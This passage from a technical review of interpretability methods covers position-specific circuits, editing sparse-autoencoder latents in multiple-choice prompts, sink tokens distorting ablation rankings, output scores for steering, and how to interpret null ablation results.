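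Haklay and colleagues later extended position-specific attribution to prompts of different lengths. They divided each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both counted as the subject. They also estimated separately how one token's key, query or value affects an attention head's output, which showed where tokens exchange information. Their position-specific circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with far fewer connections than circuits that treat all positions alike. Some of this reduction is expected, because a circuit without positions must include each connection at every token.

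The method still adds up the effects within each span, so the choice of spans matters. One task is to produce a year later than a given starting year. When a language model chose the spans without help, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits reproduced the behaviour less well. When it also had information on which tokens influenced the answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human researchers had done, and the results were about as good as theirs.

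### Editing different parts of a multiple-choice question

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) edited latents in different parts of the same kind of prompt. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and questions from eight datasets. They looked for latents whose activations predicted wrong answers and discarded those that mostly tracked the prompt's format, its topic or the letter of the correct answer, which left 55 for the main tests.

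They measured the answer margin, which is the model's score (logit) for the correct letter minus its score for the strongest wrong letter. A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer. They edited one latent at a time, replacing its activation z_t with a value τ_t at every token of the chosen span. This value took three forms:

| Replacement | τ_t |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | μ |
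| Upward | z_t + λσ, with λ = 1, 2 or 4 |

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, over all prompts, of the latent's highest activation in the span of each prompt. The next table combines the results of all five edits and compares the selected latents with randomly chosen ones that were also active on the test prompts.

| Edited span | Latents | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
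|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | Selected | 0.154 | 0.159% | 0.723% |
| Final prompt token | Random | 0.237 | 0.347% | 0.462% |
| Question | Selected | 0.158 | 0.170% | 0.145% |
| Question | Random | 0.135 | 0.013% | 0.119% |
| Answer options | Selected | 0.216 | 0.209% | 0.172% |
| Answer options | Random | 0.159 | 0.111% | 0.056% |

A researcher who edited only the final token would conclude that the selected latents matter less than random ones. Editing the question or the options gives the opposite result. But when Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and other differences, the selected latents' advantage over random ones in margin change remained clear only for edits to the options.

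The effects of the selected latents varied in sign across prompts. In all three spans, the average signed change in the margin was between −0.005 and +0.016, far smaller than the average absolute change. Averaging the signed effects over prompts would therefore make these latents seem to have almost no effect.

Corrections were also very rare. The 35 corrections from editing the question or the options came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt, because the researchers tested each combination with all five edits. Editing just the text of the correct option corrected six answers, and editing just the text of the strongest wrong option corrected none, which is too few for a useful comparison.

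The spans differ in length, so these results do not isolate the effect of position. A typical edit to the question or options covered about 33 tokens, compared with one for the final-token edit. The selected latents changed the margin about equally in the question and at the final token, which suggests a much larger effect per edited token at the end of the prompt. However, only 20 of the 55 latents were active enough for the final-token test, so the comparison is also between different sets of latents.

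The replacement values may be too weak to show what rare latents can do. At the final token, the median selected latent fired on about 0.13% of prompts. The mean μ and standard deviation σ appear to include the prompts where it was inactive. If its activation is A whenever it fires, then μ is 0.0013A and σ is about 0.036A. Replacing its value with the mean is then almost the same as ablating it, and even the strongest upward edit adds only about 15% of its usual activation.

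This may also help explain the result for a comparison method adapted from HalluSAE, an earlier hallucination detector. Its latents changed the margin at the final token by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the selected latents did, but they did not correct significantly more answers. They were active on a median of 58% of prompts, so their σ was probably much larger relative to their usual activation.

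The best position for reading a latent differed from the best position for editing it. Classifiers using latent activations at the final token ranked a random wrong answer above a random correct one 71.5% of the time, compared with 56.9%, close to chance, for activations from the question. But editing the selected latents outperformed editing random ones in the question and options, and not at the final token.

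### Importance rankings dominated by sink tokens

Researchers can also rank the importance of latents by how much the model's loss rises when each one is ablated at every token of ordinary text. Delisle and Tan tested whether such rankings depend on the dictionary's random initialization. They trained several dictionaries on the same activations and counted a latent as recurring if another dictionary had one with a similar decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

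In GPT-2, the most damaging latents were less reproducible than average. On average, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in another training run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause is the top component, the direction along which sink tokens have their massive activations. A dictionary can represent it with one latent or divide it among several. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per dictionary that represent it together, and the division differs between training runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 latents share the top component and fire almost exclusively at BOS, and only 3% of them recurred across training runs.

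Suppose that a sink token has a component of 10,000 along the top direction v, and that two latents reconstruct it. Each decoder direction points mostly sideways, along a direction u at right angles to v:

d_1 = 0.2v + 0.98u

d_2 = 0.2v − 0.98u

With an activation of 25,000 each, their parts along v add up to 10,000 and their parts along u cancel.

| Latents left in place | Along v | Along u |
|---|---|---|
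| Both | 10,000 | 0 |
| d_2 only | 5,000 | −24,500 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one of the two latents halves the useful component and leaves a large perpendicular component that the ablated latent had cancelled. This makes the reconstruction error 2.5 times as large as when both latents are missing. The loss rises because that cancellation is lost, so the rise does not show that either latent represents something the model uses.

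Delisle and Tan confirmed this in Qwen-2.5-7B by removing only part of each latent's contribution. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for the 50 most damaging latents.

| Removed part | Sum of 50 separate ablations | All 50 ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Along the top component | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Outside the top component | 5.07 | 1.98 |

When the researchers ablated one latent at a time, nearly all the damage came from the sideways part. When they ablated all 50 together, many of the sideways parts cancelled, and losing the top component did more harm. The total damage for the whole contribution was similar in both cases.

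The simplest correction is to exclude latents aligned with the top component from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with that component was at least 0.01, which removed 2.3% of the active latents in GPT-2 and 0.7% in Llama. The table gives the share of latents that recurred in another training run.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
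| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |

Ablating one of the new top latents in GPT-2 raises the loss by only 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original top 50. Training the dictionary after removing the top component improves recurrence similarly.

Excluding sink positions from the ablation should also work in some models. If the mask is 0 at BOS, ablating any of Llama's 62 latents changes almost nothing, so they should drop out of the ranking. A latent that fires both at BOS and in ordinary text would remain, ranked by the effect of ablating it in the text. Qwen would need a mask that is also 0 at its later sinks. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the ranking with sinks masked, so the benefit is an inference.

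The closest test replaced a latent's activation with other values it takes in real text, instead of with zero. In GPT-2, when the replacements were drawn from all of the latent's values, including zeros, only 4% of the top 50 latents recurred. Replacing only positive activations, with positive values from similar token positions, raised this to 87%. A latent that helps represent the first token probably has a similar value there in most texts, so the replacement preserves the balance. The same method reached only 52% in Qwen, probably because Qwen's later sinks vary in position between texts.

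The ranking also affects which latents researchers choose for steering. In Pythia-1.4B, steering with five latents from the original top 50 never switched a verb between "is" and "are", but choosing them from the corrected top 50 worked in 31.9% of cases. The original choices may have failed because many of them represent sink tokens, whose activations hardly differ between the singular and plural sentences.

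### Output scores

Ablation measures what a latent contributes when it fires, but for steering, researchers need to know what happens when they raise its activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduced a quick test of this, called the output score.

They first list the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most favours when they pass it directly through the model's output layer. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest latent activation on that prompt. If the highest-ranked token on the list has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

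P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. A high score means that raising the latent makes the model likely to produce a word from the list immediately.

Arad and colleagues measure the effect in the model's next-token prediction, which it makes at the last prompt position, but they do not specify which prompt tokens they edit. If they edit only the last token, the score measures that position's direct effect on the prediction, whereas if they edit every token, it also includes the effects of earlier edits that attention carries forward. Their largest activation could also come from the BOS token, where the encoder may be unreliable. They replace the original activation with the edited reconstruction, so the missing error term can affect the score too.

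A latent can affect the output even when its output score is low. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary", and the words on its list are forms of "primary". Its output score is almost zero, but strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The score doesn't capture this effect because it is based on the words on the list, which don't include "school".

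Output scores still help to select latents for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the mean steering score on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores Wu and colleagues reported for latents. The filter removes some concepts from the test, and the remaining ones may be easier to steer towards.

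*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* proposes a test that measures how much raising a latent changes the whole next-token distribution, so it needs no word list. Selecting latents this way improved steering on three models by 52.5% compared with selecting them by output scores. This kind of test could detect the "primary" latent's effect on "school", but it measures only the next token, so it can miss effects that appear later in a reply.

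### What a null result shows

Suppose ablating a latent at one token doesn't change the output. If the latent was inactive there, the ablation changed nothing, so the result provides no information about the latent. If it was active, the result shows that the model could give the same output on this prompt without the latent's contribution at that token.

The latent may still affect the output elsewhere. The model may have a second copy of the information at another token, as in the example with two mentions of a bridge. Attention in layers before the edit may also have copied the information to later tokens. In that case, editing the original token in a late layer has no effect, but editing the same subject's latent in an early layer might change the output.

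Researchers can also measure the effect of an edit too early or on the wrong output. An edit at the last prompt token may leave the next word unchanged but affect a later sentence. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a concept stored in the keys and values barely affected the answer until the prompt included an explanation of how the model might detect it. If a latent fires only once a word is in the text, ablating it there cannot affect the choice of that word.

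Even if ablating a latent has no effect, steering it may have one, because steering can raise the latent far above its normal value. A stronger edit may also have an effect when a weak one doesn't. Researchers can check whether their test is sensitive enough by making an edit of the same size at the same token with a direction already known to affect the output. If that edit also has no effect, the experiment provides little evidence about the latent.

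An average effect near zero across prompts can mean that the latent does nothing, or that it helps on some prompts and harms on others, as in the multiple-choice experiments. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the average absolute effect as well as the signed average, provided that they compare the absolute effect with that of random latents.

Ablating the latent at every token is a stronger test, because no other position can then supply the latent's contribution. If the output still doesn't change, the latent wasn't necessary for that output on those prompts, though another latent or the error term may carry the same information. Ablating related latents together can test whether they carry it, but the result applies to the group and not to any one latent.
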